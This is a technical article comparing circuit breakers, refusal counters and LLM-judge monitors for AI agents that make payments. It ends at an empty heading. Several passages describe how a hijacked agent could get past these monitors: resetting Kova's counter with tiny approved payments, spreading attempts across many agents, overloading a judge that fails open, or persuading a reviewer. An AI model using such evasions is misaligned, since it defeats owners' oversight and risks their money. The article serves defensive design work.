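Kova's wallet software checks each payment against the owner's rules, such as a spending limit or a list of approved addresses, then allows it, denies it, or holds it for approval. After five denials in a row, the wallet denies every payment for five minutes. Kova's *Production Deployment* warns that this includes small payments the rules would normally permit.

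Kova resets its count of denials to zero after one allowed payment, on the reasoning that a successful transaction proves the agent is behaving correctly. But in Kova's simplified published code, the wallet updates the count as soon as the rules approve a payment, before signing and sending it, so a payment that then fails on the blockchain would also reset the count. The production guide also describes the breaker as protection against network outages, which seems wrong, because an outage isn't a denial and wouldn't add to the count.

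AgentValet's *The auto-suspension safeguard* describes a count that covers more kinds of failure. AgentValet passes an agent's calls to outside platforms and suspends the agent from all of them after three failed calls in a row. A call fails if the agent has a wrong signature, an expired credential, or insufficient permission, or if AgentValet's own software breaks down. Errors from the platform also count unless an automatic retry fixes them, so an outage at a platform can lead AgentValet to suspend an agent that is working properly. Any successful call resets the count.

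PolicyLayer applies its breaker to payments over x402, a protocol for small web payments. The breaker stops all x402 payments after ten consecutive violations of the owner's rules, but the agent can carry on with other work. The rules listed in PolicyLayer's *x402 Policy Enforcement* include spending limits, approved recipients, a maximum number of requests per minute, and a ban on duplicate payments.

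The ban on duplicate payments lets this breaker catch some retry loops. If an agent kept paying for the same item, the payments would normally all succeed. According to PolicyLayer's *What is 402 Retry Logic?*, the software blocks a second payment to the same address within a set time, so the loop produces refusals instead.

Exceeding a spending cap can also trip the breaker. PolicyLayer's sample settings allow $10 a day for each seller. Suppose the agent from the first section makes its 45 purchases a minute, at $1 each, from one seller. The first ten go through, the next ten are refused as violations, and the breaker trips in under half a minute. With only the cap, the agent could spend another $10 after midnight, but a freeze that only a person can lift would keep it stopped.

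PolicyLayer argues for breakers by citing a loop that ran for 11 days at a company called GetOnStack and cost $47,000. But its account doesn't suggest that a rule refused any of the calls. If none were refused, a breaker that counts violations would not have tripped. The loop also averaged only about $3 a minute, so the velocity breaker set to $10 a minute might not have tripped either.

### Requests that wait for a person

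Some payments need the owner's approval, so a breaker needs a rule for counting requests that are still pending. Counting them as refusals could freeze an agent that was following the rules, and counting them as successes could let a hijacked agent clear its count of refusals by requesting a payment the owner would never approve. Kova leaves the count unchanged, and AgentValet doesn't count a queued call as a failure. PolicyLayer's description of its breaker doesn't cover pending requests.

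If the owner then refuses a request, the wallet in Kova's simplified code still records only the first decision, "pending", so an agent could apparently keep sending requests after each refusal without tripping the breaker. The owner may approve some of them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers caught a dangerous command planted among routine requests.

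AgentValet's connecting software waits up to about 50 seconds for an answer to an approval request, according to AgentValet's *How pending approvals work for agents*. The request expires after 10 minutes by default.

### What the agent learns about the freeze

Kova gives the agent the reason for the freeze and the number of seconds left. If the agent acts on this information, it is much more useful than Fairvisor's instruction to retry after one second. Kova suggests that operators instruct their agents in advance to stop and inform the user. The agent can also look up the breaker's threshold, its cooldown and whether it is open. This helps a well-behaved agent avoid pointless attempts, but it also gives an attacker the same information.

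AgentValet tells the agent that it is suspended and gives it a reference number for reporting the problem. PolicyLayer immediately notifies the operator with details of the violations, but doesn't describe any message to the agent.

### Three, five or ten

AgentValet is the only one of the three companies to explain its limit, which is three failures. It considers one too few, because brief faults are common, and five or ten too many, because a misbehaving agent could do real damage before then. Three is supposed to be the smallest number that filters out the brief faults. AgentValet offers no measurements to support this, and operators can't change the setting.

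By that argument, both competitors are too lenient. Kova explains why a wallet needs a breaker but not why it should trip after five refusals, and PolicyLayer gives no reason for choosing ten. Operators can change both limits.

The damage from a refusal also differs between products. Five denied payments at Kova cost the owner nothing directly, but a failed call at AgentValet may have taken effect on the platform before the error came back. *Circuit Breaker Plugin*, the manual for an add-on that guards agents' tools, gives a default limit of five failures in a row, but its example for a payment tool allows only two, to reduce the risk of paying twice.

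How well each number filters noise depends on how often a healthy agent fails. If every attempt fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the first run of *K* failures takes on average

(1/pᴷ − 1) / (1 − p)

attempts. With one failure in five, that is 155 attempts for *K* = 3, about 3,900 for *K* = 5, and about 12 million for *K* = 10. With one failure in twenty, even a limit of three would last for about 8,400 attempts. AgentValet's choice is therefore reasonable for an agent that rarely fails, but it would freeze an agent with frequent random failures every day or two if the agent made 100 calls a day.

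### Four refusals and one success

Counting consecutive refusals also has the weakness shown in the first section, that an occasional success resets the count. Suppose an agent's attempts repeat a pattern of four refusals followed by one success. The rules refuse 80% of its attempts, but the count never exceeds four, so Kova's and PolicyLayer's breakers never trip, while AgentValet's trips at the third attempt.

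An attacker could produce this pattern on purpose. A hijacked agent with a Kova wallet can look up the threshold of five, make four forbidden attempts, and then send a tiny payment to an approved address. Each payment lets it make four more attempts.

The Go package *brakes* has a breaker that measures the share of recent actions that failed. The operator sets the largest acceptable share and the sample size, which is the number of recent actions the breaker measures. Like Hystrix, it can't trip until it has a full sample. Suppose the limit is 50%, the sample size is ten, and every refused payment counts as a failure. After ten attempts in the pattern above, eight have failed. The successes in between don't clear those failures, so the breaker refuses the eleventh attempt.

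Two programming agents have limits on both consecutive refusals and refusals over a longer span. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second model reviews Codex's requests to go beyond its normal permissions. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a similar reviewer hands decisions back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

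The table applies these thresholds to payment attempts and gives the attempt at which each breaker would trip.

| Breaker | All refused | Four refused, one allowed | Two refused, one allowed | One refused, two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentValet: 3 in a row | 3 | 3 | never | never |
| Kova: 5 in a row | 5 | never | never | never |
| PolicyLayer: 10 in a row | 10 | never | never | never |
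| *brakes*: 50% of the last 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | never |
| Codex: 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 | 3 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Claude Code: 3 in a row or 20 in total | 3 | 3 | 29 | 58 |

A breaker that trips on the share of recent attempts refused is slow at the start of a session because it needs a full sample first. If the agent's last ten actions all succeeded, five or six refusals are enough to trip it. It is also more likely to trip by chance than a breaker that requires five refusals in a row. If one attempt in five fails at random, there is a 3% chance that at least half of the first ten fail.

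Operators also need to know which actions go into the share. *brakes* monitors calls to the model as well as to tools. An agent normally calls its model before each payment attempt, and those calls succeed, so if four in every five payment attempts are refused, refusals make up only 40% of its actions. The breaker would never trip at a limit of 50%, but at 30% it would trip after ten actions (five payment attempts).

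Slow attempts can also keep a share breaker from tripping. *Circuit Breaker Plugin* trips if there were at least ten calls in the last 60 seconds and at least half of them failed. An agent that makes one attempt every ten seconds never reaches ten calls, and in the four-and-one pattern it never reaches the plugin's limit of five failures in a row either. *brakes* avoids this problem because it samples the latest actions, however long they took.

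ralph-starter's *Circuit Breaker* takes yet another approach. This program, which runs programming agents in a loop, stops after three failures in a row or after the same error has occurred five times in total, and a success clears only the first count. Before comparing errors, it replaces every number with the same letter. If it guarded payments, refusals of $40 and $41 would therefore count as the same error, and an agent couldn't avoid the limit by changing the amount.

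### When a healthy agent gets refused

The formula for runs of failures assumes that each failure is independent, but the failures that freeze healthy agents often share a cause. For example, an expired credential makes every attempt fail until somebody renews it. Raising the limit from three to ten then delays the false trip by only seven attempts.

AgentValet lists expired credentials, outdated keys and permissions revoked without telling the agent among the common causes of its suspensions. Counting refusals doesn't distinguish these from a takeover, because a hijacked agent and one that recently lost its permission both ask for things they aren't allowed to have.

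A mistaken or outdated rule has the same effect. PolicyLayer can tie a seller's website to one payment address and refuse any other, because a sudden change may mean someone has hijacked the site. But the seller may simply have moved to a new wallet. Ten attempts to pay the new address would stop the agent's payments to every other seller too.

A breaker can also combine badly with other rules. Kova's sample production settings allow ten payments a minute and trip the breaker after five denials in a row. If an agent submits 15 legitimate invoices at once, the first ten go through and the other five are denied, which trips the breaker. The agent then has to wait five minutes under Kova's default cooldown, though it could have paid the rest within a minute without the breaker.

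Programmers often write a test before the code that will pass it, so the test should fail at first. For this kind of work, ralph-starter's setting raises the limit on consecutive failures from three to five, but lowers the limit on occurrences of the same error from five to three.

There is little data on how often any of this happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* provides the closest figure, which is that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions by the company's employees. If these errors were random, three in a row would occur about once in 16 million actions, and 20 in total would accumulate after about 5,000. But according to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems, so the errors probably cluster and runs of three are much more common than this estimate.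 Anthropic doesn't report how often the breaker trips.

The company gives this error rate as a reason not to stop an agent at the first refusal. A wrongly blocked agent usually finds another way to do the job, so the mistake results in just one retry. That works for programming, where there are often several ways to reach a goal, but an agent that has to pay a particular invoice can't pay a different recipient instead.

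An operator can sometimes find the cause of a lock in the log. Repeated failures on one platform suggest an expired credential, and attempts to pay a series of unfamiliar addresses suggest a takeover. The counter lacks this information because it records only whether each attempt succeeded or failed.

### One agent can freeze the others

A shared counter makes false trips worse. Kova keeps one count of denials for the whole wallet unless the operator gives each agent its own identifier. Kova warns that a malicious agent sharing that count could trigger five denials on purpose to block the others. With the default cooldown, it would need only about 60 requests an hour to keep the wallet locked almost all the time.

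A shared counter can also keep the breaker from catching the agent that causes the trouble. Suppose ten agents take turns using a wallet, and the rules refuse everything one of them attempts. The other nine make ordinary payments, each of which resets the count to zero. The count never exceeds one, so the breaker doesn't trip.

Separate counters solve both problems. Kova offers them as an option, and AgentValet always uses them. *brakes* keeps a separate count for each run that has an identifier, but all runs without one share a single count. This still gives some protection if a programmer forgets the identifier, but one bad run can halt every other unlabelled run.

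As with separate spending counts, though, the agents' allowances add up. An attacker who controls 20 agents, each with a limit of five, can make four forbidden attempts with each, or 80 in total, without tripping a breaker.

The counter must also attribute each attempt to the right agent. AgentValet counts a call with an invalid signature as a failure, presumably by relying on the agent name given in the call, even though it couldn't verify the sender. If so, an outsider who knows an agent's name could suspend that agent with three forged calls. Ignoring calls with invalid signatures would prevent this, but AgentValet would then miss an agent that keeps using the wrong key.

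### Who may end the freeze

Kova's breaker resets itself after the cooldown, and no command resets it sooner, so an agent can't end its own freeze. The cooldown is meant to give the operator time to investigate, but five minutes is short for that, particularly at night, and the sample production settings cut it to one minute.

An agent that ignores the freeze and tries once a second would get about 59 attempts an hour past the breaker with the five-minute cooldown, and about 277 with the one-minute cooldown. The rules still check each of these attempts, so the risk is that the rules wrongly allow some of them.

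AgentValet requires a person to resume the agent. According to AgentValet's *Suspend or reactivate an agent*, the agent keeps its keys and permissions, its failure count resets to zero, and the log records who resumed it. The company advises operators to read the log first, because an agent resumed without a diagnosis often trips the breaker again within minutes. However, operators can resume the agent without reading it.

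PolicyLayer supports both methods and calls the manual one safer because it ensures that a person reviews the incident. It also argues that an unnecessary halt is better than a missed loop. That depends on what the agent does. Halting an agent that buys advertising may do little harm, but halting one that pays suppliers could make it miss a deadline.

The best reset method depends on whether the cause of the refusals will go away with time. A platform outage ends by itself, and so does a refusal for making too many payments in a minute. A missing permission or a hijacked agent needs a person. By this standard, Kova and AgentValet would each be better served by the other's reset method. AgentValet counts outages but waits for a person. Kova counts only violations of the owner's rules, many of which will recur after five minutes, yet it resets automatically.

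Kova does require a person to reset another of its breakers, which stops all transactions if the wallet fails to write to its audit log three times in a row. Operators can't turn this breaker off.

When Claude Code's reviewer reaches its refusal limit, the user can resume automatic operation by approving the blocked action. For runs without a user, Anthropic originally described ending the program. According to its current documentation, the agent instead continues without the blocked action, so reaching the limit no longer freezes those runs.

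A compromise is to limit the number of automatic resets. shyanming's *Your Agent Needs an Allowance* describes a service that pauses a customer's AI operations when they reach a spending cap and resumes them in the next billing period. If this happens three times within three months, a person has to lift the third pause. shyanming sells the service and wrote about it a week after launching it, before any customer's account had hit the cap.

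A similar rule could work with a refusal counter, over a shorter period. Suppose Kova's wallet could reset itself up to twice a day, after which it needed a person to reset it. An agent stuck in a loop would trip the breaker for the third time after about ten minutes and 15 refused attempts, and would stay frozen. An agent that hit a brief fault would resume work after five minutes without anyone's help, but a hijacked agent would get two extra chances.

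The same service keeps a list of what each pause turned off and restores only those items. A reset that turned everything back on would also restart anything the owner had stopped before the pause, such as a weekly order of printer paper. AgentValet avoids this problem by changing only the agent's status, not its permissions.

If a freeze lasts until a person responds, the system also needs to notify that person. shyanming's service announces each pause in the app, by email, and in a banner that gives the reason and the date of the next automatic restart. shyanming considers a silent pause more damaging to customers' trust than the overspending it prevents.

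## A monitor that combines signals and freezes the agent on a blockchain

Agent Guardrails, a monitor for agents that pay on the Solana blockchain, checks both spending, as Fairvisor's breaker does, and refusals, as Kova's does, along with a dozen other warning signs. A language model then judges the suspicious payments, and if it decides against the agent, the monitor freezes the agent's wallet on the blockchain.

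The monitor is a small project that its developers built for a programming competition. It isn't among the winners or honourable mentions in Colosseum's *Announcing the Winners of the Solana Frontier Hackathon* (2026), which reports 2,857 entries. The developers publish no error rates, and nobody appears to have tested the monitor independently or released a later version. How well the documented design works is therefore unknown.

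### One payment, five stages

Suppose an agent is stuck in a loop and makes ten $5 payments a second, each within the owner's limits. The agent can't move the money directly, because a program on the blockchain controls the account. According to Agent Guardrails' *System Architecture*, this program checks that the agent isn't frozen, that the payment goes to an approved service, and that the amount fits the limit per payment and the daily budget. The tenth payment passes these checks, so it goes through.

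Only then does the monitor learn about the payment, whereas Fairvisor checks each request in advance. Helius, a company that tracks activity on Solana, reports the payment to the project's server, which takes it through the five stages in Agent Guardrails' *Monitoring Pipeline*:

1. **Ingest.** The server extracts the agent's identity, the amount and the service it paid, and stores them.
2. **Prefilter.** The server compares the payment with a set of fixed rules, which takes about 5 milliseconds. If no rule matches, it allows the payment and stops here. The tenth payment within a minute matches the rule for bursts.
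3. **Judge.** A language model answers "allow", "flag" or "pause", with a reason and a confidence score. This typically takes 0.8 to 1.5 seconds.
4. **Executor.** If the answer is "pause", the server sends a freeze order to the blockchain, which confirms it in 0.4 to 0.8 seconds. From then on, the program refuses all the agent's payments.
5. **Reporter.** A language model writes a report for the owner, based on the last 24 hours of payments and verdicts.

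The report can help the owner decide whether to restart the agent. But the model has only the payment records, so it can describe a burst without finding the bug that caused it.

### Rules for speed and refusals

Four of the prefilter's rules concern velocity or failed payments.

| Rule | Condition | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Elevated frequency | 3 to 9 transactions in 60 seconds | medium |
| Burst | 10 or more transactions in 60 seconds | high |
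| Hourly spike | last hour's spending above half the daily budget | high |
| Failure rate | more than 30% of recent transactions failed | medium |

The frequency rule is easy to trigger. An agent that makes 10,000 evenly spaced payments a day makes about seven a minute, so all of them would go to the judge. Agent Guardrails assumes that only 30% would, and estimates the cost at $4.20 a day. Reviewing them all at $0.0014 each would still cost only $14 a day, but each additional review could cause a false trip.

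The hourly rule can catch slow loops, such as the earlier one that pays $1.58 once a minute and so never reaches three payments in 60 seconds. With a daily budget of $100, that loop would match the hourly rule on its 32nd payment, after about half an hour. The budget alone would take twice as long to stop it.

The failure rule would match an agent whose attempts repeat the pattern refused, allowed, allowed, which Kova, AgentValet, PolicyLayer and *brakes* all miss. But it's unclear whether refused payments reach the monitor. The program on the blockchain reports a payment only after it has passed every check. Yet several of the prefilter's rules look for payments over the owner's limits, which the program should already have refused. If the server never receives refusals, those rules are useless and the monitor can't detect a burst of blocked payments.

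The project's demonstration doesn't settle this. Agent Guardrails' *Demo Walkthrough* describes a scripted attack on Solana's test network. The judge flags two payments and pauses the agent at the third, two seconds after the first. But the first payment goes to an unapproved service, so the program should have refused it. The burst rule also matches after three payments in four seconds, although the published rule requires ten in a minute.

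### What the judge knows

The rules are too loose to be the only basis for freezing an agent. One matches any agent with fewer than five past payments, and another matches any payment more than three hours from the agent's usual time. If 30% of a healthy agent's payments match some rule, freezing at every match would stop it after about three payments on average. The judge weighs the signals together, because a payment at an odd hour may mean nothing, but a burst of growing payments at that hour is more worrying.

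The judge receives the owner's limits, the payment details, the agent's last 20 transactions, its spending so far that day, and the rules that matched. It also receives the agent's average payment, typical frequency and active hours. These averages matter because, at ten payments a second, the last 20 transactions cover only two seconds, but a new agent has no useful averages.

The list doesn't include the owner's instructions to the agent. An agent told to buy 30 tickets when a sale opens can leave the same payment record as one that buys 30 by mistake. Anthropic tried a version of Claude Code's reviewer that saw the agent's actions but not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for. Giving the payment judge the owner's instructions might prevent similar false trips. Giving it the agent's own explanations would be riskier.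 Anthropic withholds them from its reviewer because the agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

### What leaves before the freeze

The project aims to freeze the agent less than three seconds after the first flag. An agent making ten $5 payments a second could spend up to $150 in that time, on top of the $50 for the first ten payments. The prefilter, judge and blockchain typically take 1.2 to 2.3 seconds in total, enough for the agent to spend $60 to $115, but that doesn't include the time Helius takes to report a payment. The loss grows if the judge flags a few payments before it decides on a pause.

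The freeze order can also fail. The server retries after 1, 2 and 4 seconds, which adds at least seven seconds and $350. If the retries fail too, the server logs an alert for a person while the agent keeps running.

Retrying helps if the network is briefly unavailable, but it can't fix a bad configuration. According to Agent Guardrails' *SDK Reference*, only the owner and up to three monitors named in the agent's policy may freeze the agent. The sample policy in its *Quick Start* names no monitors, so a developer who copied it would have a monitor that could detect a runaway agent but not freeze it.

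Checking less often can be enough when spending rises slowly. Chedal, in *The Cost Circuit Breaker*, describes a script that reads the logs of his company's nine agents every 30 minutes and adds up the last 24 hours of model costs. Normal spending is $15 to $20 a day. The script sends a warning at $50 and a more urgent alert at $100, and a person then decides what to pause. In Chedal's example of a bad day, spending rises by $7 to $18 between checks, so waiting half an hour costs little.

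The table shows how much two faster agents could spend during various delays if no budget stopped them. The first is the agent from the opening example.

| Delay | 45 payments of $1 a minute | Ten payments of $5 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds (the target) | about $2 | $150 |
| 10 seconds (with all three retries) | about $8 | $500 |
| 30 minutes (between log checks) | $1,350 | $90,000 |

Chedal prefers alerts to automatic shutdowns because stopping an agent halfway can leave a half-published article or a partly saved analysis. A person can also pause the one faulty agent and leave the others running. But he makes an exception for agents that handle financial transactions, where a loop can do damage faster than a person can respond. His team usually takes less than five minutes to respond to an alert, and in five minutes the faster agent in the table could spend $15,000.

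The daily budget on the blockchain limits these losses even if the monitor fails. With a budget of $1,000, the faster agent would spend it all in 20 seconds, and a freeze after it had spent $200 would save $800. With a budget of $200 or less, the money would be gone before a three-second freeze took effect, and the freeze would only prevent later spending.

### If the judge doesn't answer

When the language model times out or returns an error, Agent Guardrails records a flag instead of pausing the agent. The flag has a confidence score of 60% for a burst and 50% for anything else. It appears on the owner's dashboard, but the agent can keep paying. Engineers call this failing open because activity continues when a check breaks down, whereas a system that fails closed stops the activity.

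A burst of payments could even make the judge fail. Ten suspicious payments a second would require 600 model calls a minute, which may exceed the model provider's rate limit. The server would then flag the payments it couldn't review, and the loop would continue until it reached the daily budget or somebody intervened.

The argument for failing open is that an outage at the model provider would otherwise freeze healthy agents. If each payment had a 30% chance of matching a rule, 97% of healthy agents would freeze within ten payments. Only the owner can restart an agent, so an outage of a few minutes at night could stop payments to suppliers until morning. The budget would meanwhile limit the damage from any agent that was in a loop.

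On the other hand, an owner can usually make a delayed payment later but can't reverse a payment on a blockchain. An attacker who knows how the monitor behaves could also wait for an outage or try to overload the judge. According to Anthropic, Claude Code fails closed by denying the action when its server-side reviewer returns no verdict, and it can end the agent's turn after ten such responses in a row. A denial is milder than a freeze because the agent can continue with other work.

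Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide from a maker of monitoring software, recommends that safety-critical checks fail closed and less serious ones fail open. Agent Guardrails could use its existing severity ratings to do this. If the judge failed, the server could freeze an agent making a burst of payments but only flag one that paid at an unusual hour. For a wallet, this seems better than treating all signals alike, though it would still freeze some agents that are working properly but pay in batches.

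### Fewer false trips, more missed cases

A simpler monitor could freeze the agent when it makes a tenth payment within a minute, without calling a model. The judge takes an extra 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, which costs $40 to $75 in the example. It is unknown whether the judge in Agent Guardrails prevents enough false trips to justify this cost, but studies of similar judges suggest that fewer false trips come with more missed cases.

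Anthropic measured the error rates of Claude Code's two-step reviewer. The fast first step alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a second step, in which the model reasons about the flagged actions, reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but increased misses to 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases.

The reviewer did better in Anthropic's later experiment, where it blocked 89% of the planted commands, far more than the human testers did. But those commands were clearly dangerous, while a payment in a loop can look ordinary.

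*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes a similar tradeoff in a simulation of a large company's computer network. Language models reviewed security alerts and reduced false alarms from about 33 a day to about 3, but they also dismissed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected. A review took 0.9 to 6.1 seconds, depending on the model. At 6.1 seconds, the agent in the example would spend $305 before the judge decided.

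Results from financial compliance are also mixed. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), fixed rules for money-laundering alerts found 78% of the suspicious cases, but only 18% of the alerts they escalated were suspicious. Language models by themselves still weren't competitive. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) found that language models reduced reviewers' workload but cleared about 2% of the people on sanctions lists whom a rule had escalated. It recommends that people review the alerts a model dismisses. For a payment monitor, this would mean checking a sample of the judge's "allow" verdicts.

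A judge is also less predictable than a threshold. Agent Guardrails calls its verdicts deterministic, but a fixed answer format doesn't guarantee the same answer each time. Canale found that one model's verdicts could vary even at the setting meant to minimise variation. Agent Guardrails' *Dashboard Guide* describes a simulator where owners can test payment patterns before deployment. The simulator can show whether a pattern matches the burst rule, but a pattern that gets a "pause" verdict once may not get it again.

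Giving the judge model fewer decisions can limit its mistakes. In Canale's complete system, the most serious alerts went straight to human analysts, and the model could dismiss only the rest. In three simulations, the earlier stages detected 127 attacks. Alerts for 102 of them went straight to analysts, and the model dismissed none of the other 25. It did dismiss four attacks in three further simulations, so some risk remained.

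A wallet could similarly freeze at once during a burst and leave less serious signals to the judge. The judge could also review each automatic freeze and lift it if the payments looked legitimate, so a false trip might last only a few seconds. Agent Guardrails would have to change its rules to allow this, because currently only the owner can restart a frozen agent.

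## Card networks: limits on repeated declines, and agents that look like fraud

Banks and card networks counted refused payments long before AI agents could make payments. Unlike refusal counters such as Kova's and AgentValet's, their rules also depend on why a payment failed. A shop may retry a card up to 20 more times after some refusals but isn't allowed to retry it after others.

### Who decides on a card payment

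When a customer pays by card, the merchant sends a request to its own bank, the acquirer. The acquirer passes it through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer, the bank that supplied the card. The issuer approves the payment or declines it with a code that gives the reason. Under Visa's rules (2024), the issuer has 10 seconds to answer a purchase request, or 5 in Europe, after which Visa answers in its place.

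The rulebook also covers late confirmations, a common cause of retry loops. If an approval arrives after the merchant's system has stopped waiting, the merchant must cancel it. This rule applies only to messages between the merchant and the network, so it doesn't cover cases where the merchant's reply to an agent is lost.

Issuers count the transactions on each card because a thief tends to use a card faster than its owner would. The thief may guess the security code several times, or make a few small purchases to check that the card works before spending more. According to Complete Merchant Solutions' *Visa First Party Fraud Rule Updates* (2020), Visa requires busy merchants that store customers' cards to set a daily limit of at most 25 transactions per cardholder. At 45 purchases a minute, the agent from the first section would reach that limit in 33 seconds.

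### Visa's 20 retries and Mastercard's ten declines

Visa allows a merchant 20 retries in 30 days after most declines. The limit was 15 until May 2025, and many pages still give that figure. An earlier limit, described in a notice from the Mexican bank Banorte, was four retries in 16 days, which merchants routinely ignored. Visa raised the limit to 20 because issuers were approving more payments after the 15th retry, according to *Visa*, a summary of network rules by the processor TabaPay.

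Stripe, another processor, also still uses 15 as a threshold. According to *Payment blocked due to excessive retries*, it automatically blocks a payment after the 15th retry on a Visa card if it considers approval unlikely. Visa itself charges the merchant a fee starting with the 21st retry, as the processor Checkout.com explains in *Changes to Visa system integrity fees* (2026), but it doesn't block the retries.

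Mastercard moved in the opposite direction in October 2022, when it cut its daily limit from 20 declines to ten, according to the payments company Paya. The limit applies to one card at one merchant over 24 hours, and the merchant pays for each attempt beyond it. A separate 30-day limit of 35 catches slower loops. An agent that tries every three hours makes only eight attempts a day, but it reaches the 30-day limit in less than five days.

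The table combines these rules with the fees in PayPal's *How to avoid excessive retries penalties*.

| Rule | What counts | Allowed without a fee | Fee per further attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, permanent declines | same card | no retries | $0.10, or $0.25 across borders |
| Visa, other declines | same card, merchant and amount in 30 days | 20 retries | $0.10, or $0.25 across borders |
| Mastercard, daily | same card and merchant in 24 hours | 10 declines | about $0.50 in most regions |
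| Mastercard, monthly | same card, merchant and amount in 30 days | 35 retries | about $0.50 in most regions |

TabaPay treats Mastercard's 30-day period as a fixed window, while Checkout.com's *How can I reduce my Mastercard Excessive Authorization fee?* treats it as a sliding one. A merchant can safely assume the window slides, because staying under the limit in every 30-day period includes staying under it in the fixed ones.

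Visa's count has several gaps. Because the count depends on the payment amount, an agent that adds a small item to its basket before each attempt may start a new count every time. Visa also counts payments started by the cardholder separately from those started by the merchant, such as subscription renewals. And if the issuer declines a substitute card number, such as those used by phone wallets, another attempt with the real number doesn't count as a retry.

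If an agent repeats the same refused order 45 times a minute for an hour (2,700 attempts), the merchant pays about $268 in fees on a domestic Visa card or about $1,345 on a Mastercard. Charging the merchant makes sense when it decides whether to retry, as with a subscription that fails to renew. But when a customer's agent keeps resubmitting the payment, the merchant pays for retries it didn't choose, which gives it a good reason to block the card.

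### Declines that nobody should retry

Visa sorts its decline codes into four categories:

1. The issuer will never approve the payment, for example because someone reported the card stolen or the account is closed.
2. The issuer can't approve it now, for example because the account is short of money or the card has made too many withdrawals.
3. Some of the details are wrong, such as the security code.
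4. Any other reason, usually with little explanation.

The limit of 20 retries applies to the last three categories. After a Category 1 decline, the merchant must never try that card again, and Visa charges a fee for any retry.

Even a permitted retry is often pointless. The same wrong security code will be declined every time, and a charge to an empty account will fail until funds are available. Mastercard therefore adds advice codes to some declines. One means "do not try again", and seven others, used for insufficient funds, give a waiting time of between one hour and ten days.

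Mastercard used to charge a fee for retrying after a "do not try again" refusal only if the second attempt was for the same amount and drew another such refusal within 30 days. An agent could avoid the fee by changing the amount. Since January 2026, a retry for a different amount can also trigger the fee in the United States and Canada, according to TabaPay's *Important Updates to Mastercard Merchant Advice Code (MAC) Program Standards*.

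A ban on retries, like a breaker that trips at the first refusal, stops a legitimate payment whenever a decline is wrongly classified as final. Visa's *Updates to Rules for Declined Transaction Resubmission* (2020) moved four codes out of Category 1 because they could describe temporary problems and the ban was losing issuers sales. Mastercard aims for 99% accuracy when it marks a decline as final, an executive said in PYMNTS's *Mastercard*. Even at that rate, up to one in a hundred of those declines would be marked wrongly.

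The lists also change. Code 57, for a transaction the cardholder isn't permitted to make, was in Category 1 in Visa's 2024 rulebook. Visa reclassified it as a general refusal in October 2025, but according to *Changes to Visa response codes* (2026), another Checkout.com notice, it becomes a permanent refusal again on 25 October 2026. The networks' rules also differ. Mastercard bans retries on an expired card, while Visa permits them. A programmer who writes the codes into an agent's instructions would have to keep checking them.

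### From one refusal to a frozen card

Suppose an agent has a Mastercard with $30 available and tries to buy a $40 part. The issuer declines the payment for insufficient funds and advises a retry after 24 hours. If the agent tells its owner and waits, the second attempt can succeed.

If the agent ignores the code and retries 45 times a minute, its card is declined 11 times in 15 seconds. TabaPay's *Excessive Retry Rules* describes a filter that blocks a Mastercard after more than ten declines at one merchant in a calendar day. If the owner adds money at noon, the card still won't work at that shop until midnight. For a Visa card, the filter blocks further attempts at the same amount after more than 20 consecutive declines within 30 days, so that block could last for weeks. The bank TD also advises merchants to suspend cards used for many attempts.

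An agent may not learn that Stripe has blocked its retry. Stripe's immediate reply to the merchant's software is only a generic decline with the message "Your card was declined." Stripe explains in a separate notice to the merchant that it never sent the payment to the network because of earlier declines. If the merchant passes on only the first message, the agent has no reason to stop retrying.

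TabaPay's filter sets its thresholds by the reason for the decline. It blocks a Visa card at a merchant after a single Category 1 decline, because there is no point in letting an agent try a stolen card three times, as AgentValet's counter would. For other declines, the filter is more lenient than any of the wallets. Like Fairvisor, it has a shadow mode.

### A card block that needs four conditions

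All these limits apply at one merchant. An issuer sees the card's payments everywhere, so its block does more damage if it is wrong. Combo's *When can a card be automatically blocked?*, a help page from a card provider, describes a rule that tries to avoid such mistakes. Combo blocks a card only if all four of these conditions hold:

- More than 50% of the card's transactions in the last 14 days failed.
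- At least 70% of its last 15 transactions failed, which means at least 11.
- The last two failed.
- At least five days have passed since Combo warned the cardholder, which it does when the 14-day rate exceeds 30%.

If the rate falls below 30% after the warning, Combo stops monitoring the card. Pending transactions count in the calculation as well.

The 14-day rate prevents a block after a single afternoon of failures, and the last 15 transactions show whether the problem is continuing. Requiring the last two transactions to have failed avoids blocking a card that has just started working again. The five days give the owner time to fix the cause.

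Suppose an agent makes five payments a day, and all of them have succeeded for the past two weeks. On Friday evening the card runs out of money, and every payment fails from Saturday on. AgentValet's limit of three failures in a row would freeze the agent on Saturday. Under Combo's rule, the ten failures over the weekend are only 14% of the last 70 transactions, so an owner who tops up the card on Monday morning gets no warning. If nobody does anything, the warning comes on the fifth day of failures and the block on the tenth, after almost 50 failed payments.

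Random declines are even less of a problem. PayPal's *What you should know about retrying a payment* puts declines at 5% to 10% of all card transactions. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of being declined, three declines in a row would occur about once in 1,100 attempts, and the chance of at least 11 declines in any given 15 attempts would be about one in 100 million.

The drawback is a very slow reaction. Suppose a loop makes 45 refused attempts a minute on the same card, with its 70 successful payments. The failure rate passes 30% after 41 seconds and 50% after 95 seconds. By then three of the four conditions hold, but the card stays unblocked for another five days, which allows 324,000 more attempts.

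Some patterns of failure never lead to a block under Combo's rule. If every two refusals are followed by one success, ten of the last 15 transactions have failed, one short of the number required. A loop of successful purchases also makes a block less likely, because each one lowers the failure rate. The rule suits a card that fails now and then over weeks, but it needs a faster limit alongside it. That limit could be similar to Mastercard's ten declines in a day, but it would have to block the payments.

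### Legitimate agents that look like thieves

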